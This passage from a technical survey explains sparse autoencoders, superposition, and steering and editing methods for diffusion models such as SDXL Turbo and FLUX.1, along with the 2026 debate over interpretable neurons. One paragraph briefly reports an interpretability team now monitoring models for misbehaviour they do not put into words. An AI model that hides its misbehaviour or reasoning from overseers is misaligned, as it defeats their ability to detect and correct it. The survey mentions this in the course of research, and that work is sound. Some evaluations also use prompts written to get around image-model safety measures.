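A probe or a difference of means finds the direction for a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once, without labels, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers developed the method for language models and then applied it to U-Nets and diffusion transformers. In 2026, several groups questioned whether the method is necessary for language models, because their individual neurons may already be interpretable.

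### Superposition

Superposition lets a network represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but the overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose a model has only two dimensions but needs three concepts. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Ignoring negative values again gives the right two concepts, but at half their strengths. If all three are present, the vectors cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no concept is present. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time.

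It could also explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. If the first coordinate in the example is a neuron, its value rises for one concept and falls for the other two. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are the wrong units to study because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

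### Training and steering

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, use this version:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b) + c))

h' = W_dec · s + b

The encoder, W_enc, turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers, s. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any remaining negative numbers with zero. The decoder, W_dec, then rebuilds the activation, with b and c as learned constants. Each column of W_dec is the direction fᵢ of one feature, so the reconstruction is

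h' = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

with at most k terms that aren't zero. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖h − h'‖² over millions of activations. Other versions have no fixed k and add a penalty for activity, λ · Σ|sᵢ|, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In the two-dimensional example, an autoencoder with three features and k = 1 can represent each concept exactly. PCA can provide at most two directions, because its components must be at right angles.

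To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. To steer with it, they add its decoder column to the activation:

h_new = h + a · fᵢ

Surkov and colleagues add the column directly rather than changing sᵢ and decoding the result. Decoding would replace h with its imperfect reconstruction and lose whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. In 2023 Anthropic used them to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 it applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. According to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the company identified millions of concepts, whose features responded to images and to text in different languages. Features with related meanings were close together. For example,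 the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was near features related to San Francisco and California.

Anthropic then released a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature set artificially high, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts. The model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly controlled the output, but such a strong setting provides little evidence of how precise the control can be.

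### SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a version of the image generator SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt. Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn and chose the four blocks whose removal changed the images most.

For each of these blocks, they trained an autoencoder on the update, which is the block's output minus its input. The update contains only what that block adds, so a feature found in it belongs to that block. They ran the model for one step on each of 1.5 million prompts and collected a vector of 1,280 numbers at each of 256 image positions, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features and works on every position separately, so each feature also has a map of where in the image it is active.

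| Block | Part of the U-Net | Main role | Examples of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Shrinking half | Composition | Glasses, indoor plants, groups of people |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Unclear, partly position | Left side of a face, edge of the image |
| up.0.0 | Expanding half | Local detail | Suit buttons, collars, an animal's lower jaw |
| up.0.1 | Expanding half | Colour, texture and light | Animal hair, shadows, glowing lights |

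Steering with the features of the bottleneck block, mid.0, had only subtle effects. This is compatible with the results of Kwon and colleagues, who also made their edits at the bottleneck but shifted its whole feature map, in models trained on one kind of picture. The block mid.0 makes only one contribution to that map, and its model also receives a prompt.

Several tests support these descriptions. Images that strongly activated the same down.2.1 feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the best set of PCA directions, 0.65 for images that activated the same neuron, and 0.57 for random images. To test whether features act locally, Surkov and colleagues strengthened features that were already active in an image. For up.0.1, pixels changed about three times as much inside the feature's active area as outside it (68.6 against 21.9). For down.2.1, the effect spread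 much further (101.4 inside against 78.7 outside), as expected of features that control composition.

They also used GPT-4o to write a caption for each down.2.1 feature from images that activated it. Then they gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt and generated images with only that feature active in the block. These images matched the captions almost as well as the images that had activated the feature (CLIP scores of 0.19 and 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images). GPT-4o hadn't seen the generated images, so this is good evidence that the features cause what their captions describe.

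Surkov and colleagues built a test called RIEBench to compare feature-based editing with other editing methods. It starts two runs from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. A segmentation model outlines the two animals. The feature-based method ranks features by how much more active they are in the pig than in the bunny, then adds the pig's top features to the bunny's run and subtracts the bunny's top features. The test measures how well the edited image matches the pig prompt for a given amount of change to the original.

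Across 296 prompt pairs in nine categories, sparse autoencoder features gave a better trade-off than neurons in every category except deleting objects. They also outperformed a simpler method that transfers the blocks' entire updates from one run to the other. The simpler method was still highly effective, and the autoencoder's results approached those of the simpler method as the number of transferred features grew. The main advantage of features here is that a user can transfer only some of the differences.

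Features from up.0.1 contributed most to changes of colour, material, background and style, while features from up.0.0 contributed most to the other categories. The test rarely selected features from down.2.1, despite their strong effects elsewhere. Both runs start from the same noise and use nearly the same prompt, so their compositions may already be similar.

### Why one denoising step is easier to decompose

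In a one-step model, each layer computes one activation per image position, and that single pass produces the whole picture. A 50-step model computes 50 activations for the same layer and position, so a researcher must decide whether features at different steps are the same feature, and later steps may undo an edit made in an earlier one. According to Surkov and colleagues, ordinary diffusion models form composition before texture and style over successive denoising steps. In SDXL Turbo, the same order appears across the layers, where it is easier to study.

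SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance by default, so there is only one set of activations to edit. Guidance combines the predictions with and without the prompt, using weights of 1 + w and −w. Suppose a feature changes either prediction by δ. The total change depends on where the user adds it:

- Both passes: (1 + w)δ − wδ = δ
- Only the pass with the prompt: (1 + w)δ
- Added with the prompt and subtracted without it: (1 + 2w)δ

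At w = 6.5, these equal δ, 7.5δ and 14δ. Surkov and colleagues steered the original SDXL with a feature for tiger stripes. Adding the feature to both passes produced no visible stripes, even at twice the strength they used for the other options. Adding it to one pass and subtracting it from the other worked best.

Sparse autoencoders trained on activations from SDXL Turbo's single step also worked on SDXL without further training. They still explained most of the variance in activations over 20 steps, and their features could still be used to edit images.

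### Features that span many steps

A dictionary trained on one step can't show when something enters the image. Yeung and colleagues addressed this with a residualized temporal sparse autoencoder, or ReSAE, for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It treats the six activations recorded at one image position during a run as a single example. Because much of each activation is predictable from the one before, an ordinary autoencoder would spend most of its features on information that the model merely carries forward. ReSAE subtracts the predictable part first:

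rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation at the i-th recorded point, and Wᵢ and bᵢ define the best linear prediction of aᵢ from the activation at the previous point. The autoencoder receives the first activation followed by the five residuals.

If something enters the image at the third of six points with strength 1, and its strength falls by 10% at each later point, it contributes 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 to the six activations. Only the 1 remains in the residuals, so one feature can record when the change occurred. Applying the linear predictions in reverse recovers the feature's contributions to all six activations.

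Yeung and colleagues trained ReSAE on 50,000 images and compared it with an autoencoder trained on the raw sequences. In ReSAE, 64% of features had at least three-fifths of their effect at a single transition between recorded points, compared with 4% in the raw-sequence autoencoder. ReSAE explained less of the variance in the raw activations (47% against 58%) but more of the variance in the residuals (31% against 18%).

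The timing test switched the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. It then estimated the time of the switch from when the five features that changed most normally act. ReSAE identified the correct point in 60% of 1,160 cases. The autoencoder trained on raw sequences was correct in 25%, no better than guessing, because it attributed nearly every switch to the first transition.

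Separate autoencoders for each step did better than ReSAE (63% against 45%) in a related test, in which a classifier used all the features to estimate when the switch happened. But each of their features belongs to only one step, so a researcher can't follow it through the run. ReSAE also worked on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, where a classifier using five features located a switch of image category in 62% of cases, against 54% for a dictionary shared between steps. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer of each model, and they did not establish what most of the features mean or what they cause.

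He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, handle time more simply. They train one autoencoder on the U-Net bottleneck for 50 points in the noisier half of the run, and add a learned vector for the step, e(t), to each activation before encoding it. Their main concern is that unsupervised features in image models often mix related attributes, such as a smile with the shape of the cheeks. They therefore add labels in a second stage. For each concept, a linear map learns to turn the feature activities z into a shift of the bottleneck:

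Δh = Mz + m

CASL trains M and m on 1,000 photographs with nearly the same CLIP-based loss as Asyrp. It then keeps only the few features with the largest weights in M for that concept. The edit multiplies each one by its activity in the current image, so inactive features contribute nothing.

He and colleagues score edits by the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in other attributes:

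| Attribute | Asyrp | Best other method | CASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Young | 1.69 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 1.74 | 2.06 | 2.16 |

CASL had the best average score for all four edits, but its gain was large only for smiling, and scores varied widely around the averages. The score is a ratio, so it ignores the size of the edit. A change of 0.2 with side effects of 0.05 scores the same as a change of 2 with side effects of 0.5. CASL also preserved identity less well than Concept Sliders after the "young" edit, with a similarity to the original face of 0.39 compared with 0.65.

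### D-Scope

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how a dictionary's quality affects its use for editing. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers for image generation, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The autoencoders covered five layers of each model, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the activations.

A good reconstruction did not guarantee a useful dictionary. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance in its layer, but only 1.5% of its features were ever active across 256,000 image tokens. In a sample of its features, just 0.5% were active in at least 64 images, the minimum Xu and colleagues required to describe a feature. This can happen when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. If one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and another has a variance of 1, a dictionary that reconstructs only the first still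 explains 99.99% of the total.

Subtracting the average activation before training usually increased the number of features in use. With two of the three sparsity rules, it multiplied the number of describable features by 1.8 to 4.4 and improved later edits in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the third, TopK, which already gave more than 12,000 describable features, having more of them didn't consistently improve the edits.

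D-Scope lets a user find a feature for an edit by typing a description. For each feature, it takes the 64 image patches that activate the feature most and averages their vectors from SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, places images and texts in a common space. It then selects the feature whose average is closest to the description's vector. A search for "red dress" may select a feature for dresses in general. A contrastive search avoids this by using the difference between the vectors for "red dress" and "dress".

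D-Scope adds the feature's decoder column at every denoising step, but only inside an outline of the object:

h' = h + ρ · R(t) · u

where u is the column scaled to length 1 (after a small adjustment for how the activations were prepared), R(t) is the typical length of the model's activations at that step, and ρ is the strength. Xu and colleagues tested 100 changes of colour, material, pattern and shape in ten scenes each. They also tested the original SANA, which takes many steps, with the dictionaries from SANA-Sprint. As a reference they used the full difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt that describes the edited scene. This reference needs a second generated image, which D-Scope does not.

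With the contrastive search, the best single features achieved 86% of the reference's effect on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro and 86% on SANA. The averages over all dictionaries were 79%, 69% and 82%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues picked the best strength for each image after seeing the results.

The contrastive search gave a larger effect than the direct search for every dictionary in all three models, but it did not always change the rest of the image less. A single feature from the contrastive search changed the surroundings more than the full difference did on both SANA models, whichever dictionary it came from, but less on Nitro. Sparse features are therefore not always more precise controls than a dense vector. In one example, doubling the strength of a "red dress" feature gave no further gain on the dress but nearly doubled the change around it.

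Xu and colleagues suggest why an interpretable feature may work poorly for editing. The patches that activate a feature show what the encoder detects, but the effect of an edit depends on what the decoder column adds to the model. Training links the encoder and decoder only through reconstruction, so a feature can reliably detect red dresses while its decoder column also affects other parts of the picture.

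### The dispute over neurons and dictionaries

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders in language models. Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than linear probes trained on the raw activations, especially when the messages were unlike the training examples. The team gave the method lower priority afterwards. AxBench had already reported that steering with such features works much less well than prompting. Both comparisons used concepts chosen in advance, so they don't test whether sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

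Other researchers asked whether the model already contains a usable dictionary. The output of an MLP in a transformer is

MLP(m) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the fixed vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. This is the same kind of sum that a sparse autoencoder's decoder computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

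*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, makes the broadest case for neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped collect the early evidence for superposition and now argues that researchers misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Improvements to that model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data, made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

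Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron with two unrelated functions, one on each side, would still count as two single-function poles. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing of functions within a pole to gradual growth during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

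Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are counted. In 2023, an automated study that he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in an older language model as interpretable. Better tools, newer models and a different standard could each explain part of the increase.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they activate. The sparsity test kept only the strongest neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of a layer raised the prediction loss by just 2.9%.

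*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same test to 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. With the loss allowed to rise by 2.9%, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a full explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

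Other critics doubt the wider conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) makes a more specific argument for neurons, based on what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about both a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle John. By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

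Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a relative of the logit lens. For each layer, it averages the effect of small changes in the activations over many token positions, which gives a single linear map from that layer to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add noise to this average, so the readings are not exact. Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

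In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoder features were in Google DeepMind's experiments.

Sparse autoencoders still have advantages over neurons despite these results. The evidence for neurons concerns the MLPs of language models. An autoencoder can also decompose the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. In diffusion models, an autoencoder can be trained on a whole sequence of denoising steps, as in ReSAE, whereas a neuron has a separate activation at each step.

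Dictionaries also did better than neurons in the direct comparison in an image generator. Surkov and colleagues gave the neuron method 51,200 neurons per block to choose from, ten times the number of autoencoder features, and the features still gave better edits in eight of nine categories. However, Surkov and colleagues chose neurons by how active the neurons were. Choosing them by what they add to the image, as Shone and Dunlap do for text, might narrow the gap.

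Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile shifted its priorities away from decomposing whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

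## Editing FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer without a bottleneck

FLUX.1 is a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters that Black Forest Labs released in 2024. Its denoiser is a stack of 57 transformer blocks of equal width, so it has nothing like h-space, the bottleneck in the middle of a U-Net. *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching* (2023) had already noted that editing methods built on the bottleneck might not carry over to an earlier transformer, U-ViT. FLUX.1 also lacks the separate cross-attention layers that Prompt-to-Prompt relies on, so edits to its internal state have to be made elsewhere in the network.

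### Two streams of tokens

FLUX.1 receives the prompt in two forms. A T5 encoder turns it into a list of 512 text tokens, and a CLIP encoder turns it into a single vector, the pooled embedding. The network combines the pooled embedding with the step number and uses the result to scale and shift the tokens in its blocks. The noisy image is a second list of tokens. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 4,096 tokens of 3,072 numbers each for a 1024 × 1024 pixel image.

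In the first 19 blocks, known as double-stream blocks, text and image tokens have separate weights and separate residual streams. The diagrams in *DifFRACT* (2026) show that the streams meet only in joint attention. Each stream computes its own queries, keys and values, which the block concatenates before applying attention once to the whole sequence. Image tokens can therefore attend to the text and to other image tokens in a single operation, whereas a U-Net uses cross-attention for the first and self-attention for the second. Text tokens also attend to the image. The vector for "hat" changes from block to block and from one denoising step to the next in FLUX.1, whereas in Stable Diffusion it stays the same throughout the U-Net.

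The other 38 blocks are single-stream blocks, which join the two lists and process them with one set of weights. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that these blocks also compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, instead of one after the other.

*ReFlex* (2025) copies features from one image's run into another's. FLUX.1 has no bottleneck to target, so *ReFlex* takes attention features from the first 25 single-stream blocks and residual features from ten blocks around the point where the two streams merge. It uses those 25 blocks for attention because copying attention from middle and later layers had worked in earlier diffusion models.

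FLUX.1 is also a rectified flow model. Its training mixes each image x₀ with noise ε along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, ε − x₀, and the sampler follows the predicted velocity back from t = 1 (noise) to t = 0 (image). The schnell version needs one to four steps, while researchers usually run the dev version for about 30 to 50 steps.

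### Attention outputs: FluxSpace and ConceptAttention

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2025), in *FluxSpace*, compute a new editing direction in each attention layer at each step. To add glasses to a portrait, they run the layer with the original prompt c, with the edit prompt e ("eyeglasses") and with an empty prompt ∅. If ℓ is the attention output for the image tokens, the direction is

ℓ' = ℓ(e) − [ℓ(e) · ℓ(∅) / ‖ℓ(∅)‖²] · ℓ(∅)

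and the edited output is ℓ(c) + λℓ', where λ is the strength. The output for the empty prompt reflects what the layer adds on the basis of the image alone. Removing everything that points the same way leaves the part due to the edit prompt. For example, if ℓ(∅) = (2, 0) and ℓ(e) = (3, 1), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5 and ℓ' = (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1). InterFaceGAN uses the same projection to take gender out of an age direction.

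A mask confines the edit to positions that respond to the edit prompt. To build it, the method compares each image token's query with the key of the edit prompt's first token, rescales the scores to the range 0 to 1, and keeps positions that score at or above a threshold, usually 0.5. The method makes changes to the whole picture, such as a comic-book style, through the pooled embedding instead.

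Dalva and colleagues tested two edits on 60 images. In the table, "match" is the CLIP similarity between the edited image and the description, and "similarity" compares the edited image with the original. Fifty people also rated each edit from 1 to 5 on how well it showed the attribute while keeping the person's face.

| Method | Glasses, match | Glasses, similarity | Smile, match | Smile, similarity | Rating |
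|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 0.372 | 0.864 | 0.363 | 0.866 | 3.04 |
| TurboEdit | 0.363 | 0.832 | 0.369 | 0.848 | 2.75 |
| Concept Sliders on FLUX | 0.288 | 0.836 | 0.362 | 0.827 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.305 | 0.935 | 0.344 | 0.883 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | 0.318 | 0.942 | 0.350 | 0.904 | 4.19 |

FluxSpace preserved the original image best but matched the description less well than LEDITS++ and TurboEdit, which both use versions of SDXL. An unchanged image would score 1 for similarity, so a small edit has an advantage on that measure. The human ratings are better evidence because people judged the edit and the face together.

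The tests used images that FLUX.1 had generated. To edit photographs, FluxSpace uses the inversion method from RF-Inversion, which Dalva and colleagues say doesn't bring a photograph fully into the range of images the model produces.

ConceptAttention (Alec Helbling and colleagues, 2025) uses attention outputs to show where a concept is. Butt and colleagues describe the method as a linear projection of attention layers that gives sharp maps of a concept's location. Unlike DAAM's maps, which use only attention weights, maps made from attention outputs take the size of the value vectors into account. Such maps only locate a concept, and the evidence that changing attention outputs can change the concept comes from FluxSpace.

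### Massive activations

In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) looked for a small part of the residual stream that matters more than the rest. They averaged each channel (one of the stream's coordinates) over all tokens and ranked the channels by the absolute value of that average. A few channels, which they call massive activations, are far larger than the others.

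Setting the top channels to zero in five diffusion transformers, including both versions of FLUX.1, severely degraded image quality, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked channels had little effect. Zeroing the top channels in the text stream mainly weakened the match with the prompt, and doing so in the image stream also caused unnatural artefacts. This result is partly expected, because removing large values from a sum changes it more than removing small ones.

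The large channels also outline the subject of the picture. Turri and colleagues used the top 12 channels to sort image tokens into two clusters and compared these clusters with a segmentation network's outline. In FLUX.2-klein, a newer model, the overlap reached about 0.5 at layer 10, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 lowest-ranked channels.

To test control, they generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, then copied channels from the source run S into the target run T:

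X = (1 − M) ⊙ X_T + M ⊙ X_S

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and M is 1 for the chosen channels at positions inside the source's main subject and 0 elsewhere. They did this in the middle layers at every denoising step. Despite the paper's title, the best setting for FLUX.1 copied 1,024 image channels, a third of the total, and none from the text stream.

The table gives results for schnell on 3,515 pairs of prompts. Similarity runs from 0 to 100. The last column is the match with the source prompt multiplied by the match with the target prompt, so a high score requires both matches to be high.

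| Method | Similarity to source | Similarity to target | Match with both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying channels, no spatial mask | 96.3 | 3.1 | 32.4 |
| Copying channels inside the mask | 42.4 | 47.5 | 44.1 |
| Interpolating between the two latents | 39.8 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| One prompt that merges both | 45.4 | 34.2 | 46.5 |

Without the mask, copying a third of the channels reproduced almost the whole source image. Haas and colleagues found that swapping h-space features, by contrast, left the background in place. The comparison didn't include a transplant of 1,024 randomly chosen channels, so it doesn't establish that the effect depends on the size of the channels. Interpolating between the latents did nearly as well on schnell, but on dev it produced almost exactly the source image.

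Turri and colleagues also transplanted subjects from photographs. On FLUX.1 dev, their method scored higher than TokenVerse, an existing method, on similarity to the subject (77.2 versus 67.0), but lower on match with the prompt (75.3 versus 82.5).

### SHIFT: steering the text tokens

Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, steer the text stream, mainly to stop FLUX.1 from generating unwanted content. They run pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style" from the same noise and record the text tokens after each double-stream block. The vector for block l, denoising step s and token position j is a difference of means:

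v(l, s, j) = average of [X⁺(l, s, j) − X⁻(l, s, j)]

where X⁺ comes from the prompt with the concept and X⁻ from the prompt without it. They scale each vector to length 1 and subtract a multiple of it to remove the concept, or add it to introduce the concept. Then they restore the token's original length, which avoids the change in norm that can damage edits in h-space.

They recorded the whole token after each block because correcting only what the block adds would miss the difference that earlier blocks built up. Suppose a text token enters a block as X⁻ and the block adds R⁻ without the concept, and these are X⁺ and R⁺ with it. Correcting only the addition gives X⁻ + R⁺, which still lacks the earlier difference, X⁺ − X⁻.

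The strength adapts to the prompt and to the current activations:

a = γ · c · p / (1 − p)

The base strength γ is fixed. The factor c is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept, limited to the range 0 to 0.15. A linear classifier estimates p, the probability that the text tokens contain the concept. The last factor is 1 when p is 0.5 and 9 when p is 0.9, and the method caps it at 20. A prompt unrelated to the concept therefore receives little or no steering. Konovalova and colleagues also steer the pooled embedding.

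On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a nudity detector found 612 exposed body parts in schnell's unsteered output and 105 with SHIFT. The best of the other methods, which edit the model's weights, left 342. On ordinary captions, image quality hardly changed (FID rose from 31.6 to 31.9). Vectors computed on schnell also worked on dev, reducing detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for dev's own vectors. Only 1.5% of the prompts referred to nudity explicitly, and detections on the others fell by 73%, so SHIFT does more than filter keywords.

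Konovalova and colleagues then removed the cartoon dog Snoopy and varied where and when they steered. A lower CLIP score means less of Snoopy in the image.

| Double-stream blocks | Denoising steps | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.0 |
| 0 to 6 | All four | 21.7 |
| 6 to 12 | All four | 24.9 |
| 12 to 18 | All four | 26.2 |
| All 19 | First two | 18.8 |
| All 19 | Last two | 26.5 |
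| All 19 | All four | 18.7 |

Steering the pooled embedding alone also gives 26.5, so the text tokens contributed practically nothing in the last two steps. This agrees with figures that Konovalova and colleagues cite from *DifFRACT*, in which the share of influence passing through text-stream features in schnell falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. One vector from the first step worked as well as separate vectors for all four steps, which again scored 18.7, because the text tokens hardly affect the picture by the time the directions drift.

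Small objects were harder to remove. The strongest setting still left the glasses, hat or smile in 49% of images. It also changed the area around the object about twice as much as the weakest setting did (0.535 against 0.273 on a measure of visible difference).

### A curved path through block 18

SHIFT moves tokens along a straight line, as most steering methods do. Butt and colleagues tested whether attributes in FLUX.1 follow such lines. For each of ten concepts, they wrote prompts for five ordered stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same noise.

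Butt and colleagues studied what block 18, the last double-stream block, adds to the image tokens. They chose it because its additions were large and removing them had a clear effect. When they set these additions to zero, the images no longer showed the requested hair, expression or season, although all later blocks ran normally. The block is therefore necessary for these attributes. But the experiments don't show that editing it alone would be enough, because the steering vectors were added at block 18 and every later block.

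A few image tokens in this block had norms 120 to 160 times the median. Zeroing the additions to the largest 1% of tokens left the images visually unchanged, so Butt and colleagues excluded these tokens from their calculations. Turri and colleagues ran a different test in their work on massive activations, zeroing a few channels in every token, so the two results don't contradict each other.

If an attribute followed a straight line, the three middle stages would lie on the line between the two end stages. Butt and colleagues measured their distance from this line on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Every middle stage scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

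Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. One small network, e, assigns each activation x a position on the curve, and another, g, turns a position back into a point in activation space. To move by an amount a, the method adds

shift(x) = g(e(x) + a) − g(e(x))

Suppose the curve is g(z) = (z, z²). A step of 1 from position 0 adds (1, 1), and the next step of 1 adds (1, 3). The straight vector from position 0 to position 2 is (2, 4), and adding half of it at position 0 gives (1, 2), which is not on the curve. If g is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

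Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to schnell's activations in one-step generation, then reused the fitted methods for runs with more steps. "Direction" is the cosine similarity between the change in the image and the change in the description. The last two columns show the share of the real change in activations that each method fails to reproduce.

| Model | Direction, line | Direction, curve | FID, line | FID, curve | Unexplained, line | Unexplained, curve |
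|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 | 62% | 47% |
| schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 | 49% | 45% |
| dev, 50 steps | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 54% | 48% |

The straight vector tended to keep hair straight and then suddenly make it curly, while the curve produced wavy hair in between. When Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to only the first three stages and steered through all five, the curve again did better, with an FID of 61.7 against 89.1.

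Curvature may not account for the whole gain. Even the curve for hair, one of the most curved, was 75% linear by the paper's measure. KANSteer also shifts each image token differently, depending on where that token lies on the curve, whereas the fixed vector applies the same shift to every token. Testing a method that moves each token a different distance along a straight line would help separate these effects. The curve also leaves nearly half of the change in activations unexplained, so it is only a rough description of how FLUX.1 represents these attributes.

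### Steering Fields

SHIFT and KANSteer fit their vectors or curves before generation starts. Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Fields*, recompute the correction at every denoising step from the current state of the image, and apply it to the predicted velocity instead of a hidden layer. They run the network with the user's prompt, with a target such as "clothed" and with a concept to avoid such as "nude". The steered velocity v minimises

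‖v − v_user‖² + μ‖v − v_target‖² − λ‖v − v_avoid‖²

The first two terms keep v close to the user's prompt and the target, and the third pushes it away from the unwanted concept. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (v_user + μ · v_target − λ · v_avoid) / (1 + μ − λ)

With μ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The method takes a weighted combination of the network's predictions, as classifier-free guidance does, so it doesn't require choosing a layer and works on both U-Nets and transformers, but each step requires three passes through the network instead of one.

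Steering reduced the share of FLUX.1 images with detected nudity from 70.7% to 37.3% on 79 prompts from a collection of unsafe requests, and from 55.7% to 24.4% on 151 prompts written to get around safety measures. The best fine-tuning method, ESD, reached 41.9% and 31.0%. Images for harmless captions still matched their captions as well as before, but their FID relative to the unsteered images was 34.2, so steering changed them too, about as much as the other methods did.

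Facchiano and colleagues also edited photographs by adding noise to them and steering the denoising. Across 700 edits, the results matched the requested description better than those of FlowEdit, a dedicated editing method (0.271 against 0.260), but were less similar to the original photograph (0.809 against 0.865).

They argue that a fixed vector can't suit every stage of generation, but their comparison doesn't include a fixed vector. Konovalova and colleagues' experiment with separate vectors for each step seems to weaken their argument. However, those vectors were averages over many prompts, so they could adapt to the step but not to the image. KANSteer, which adapts to the current activations, beat a fixed vector.

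### Whether the bottleneck is missed

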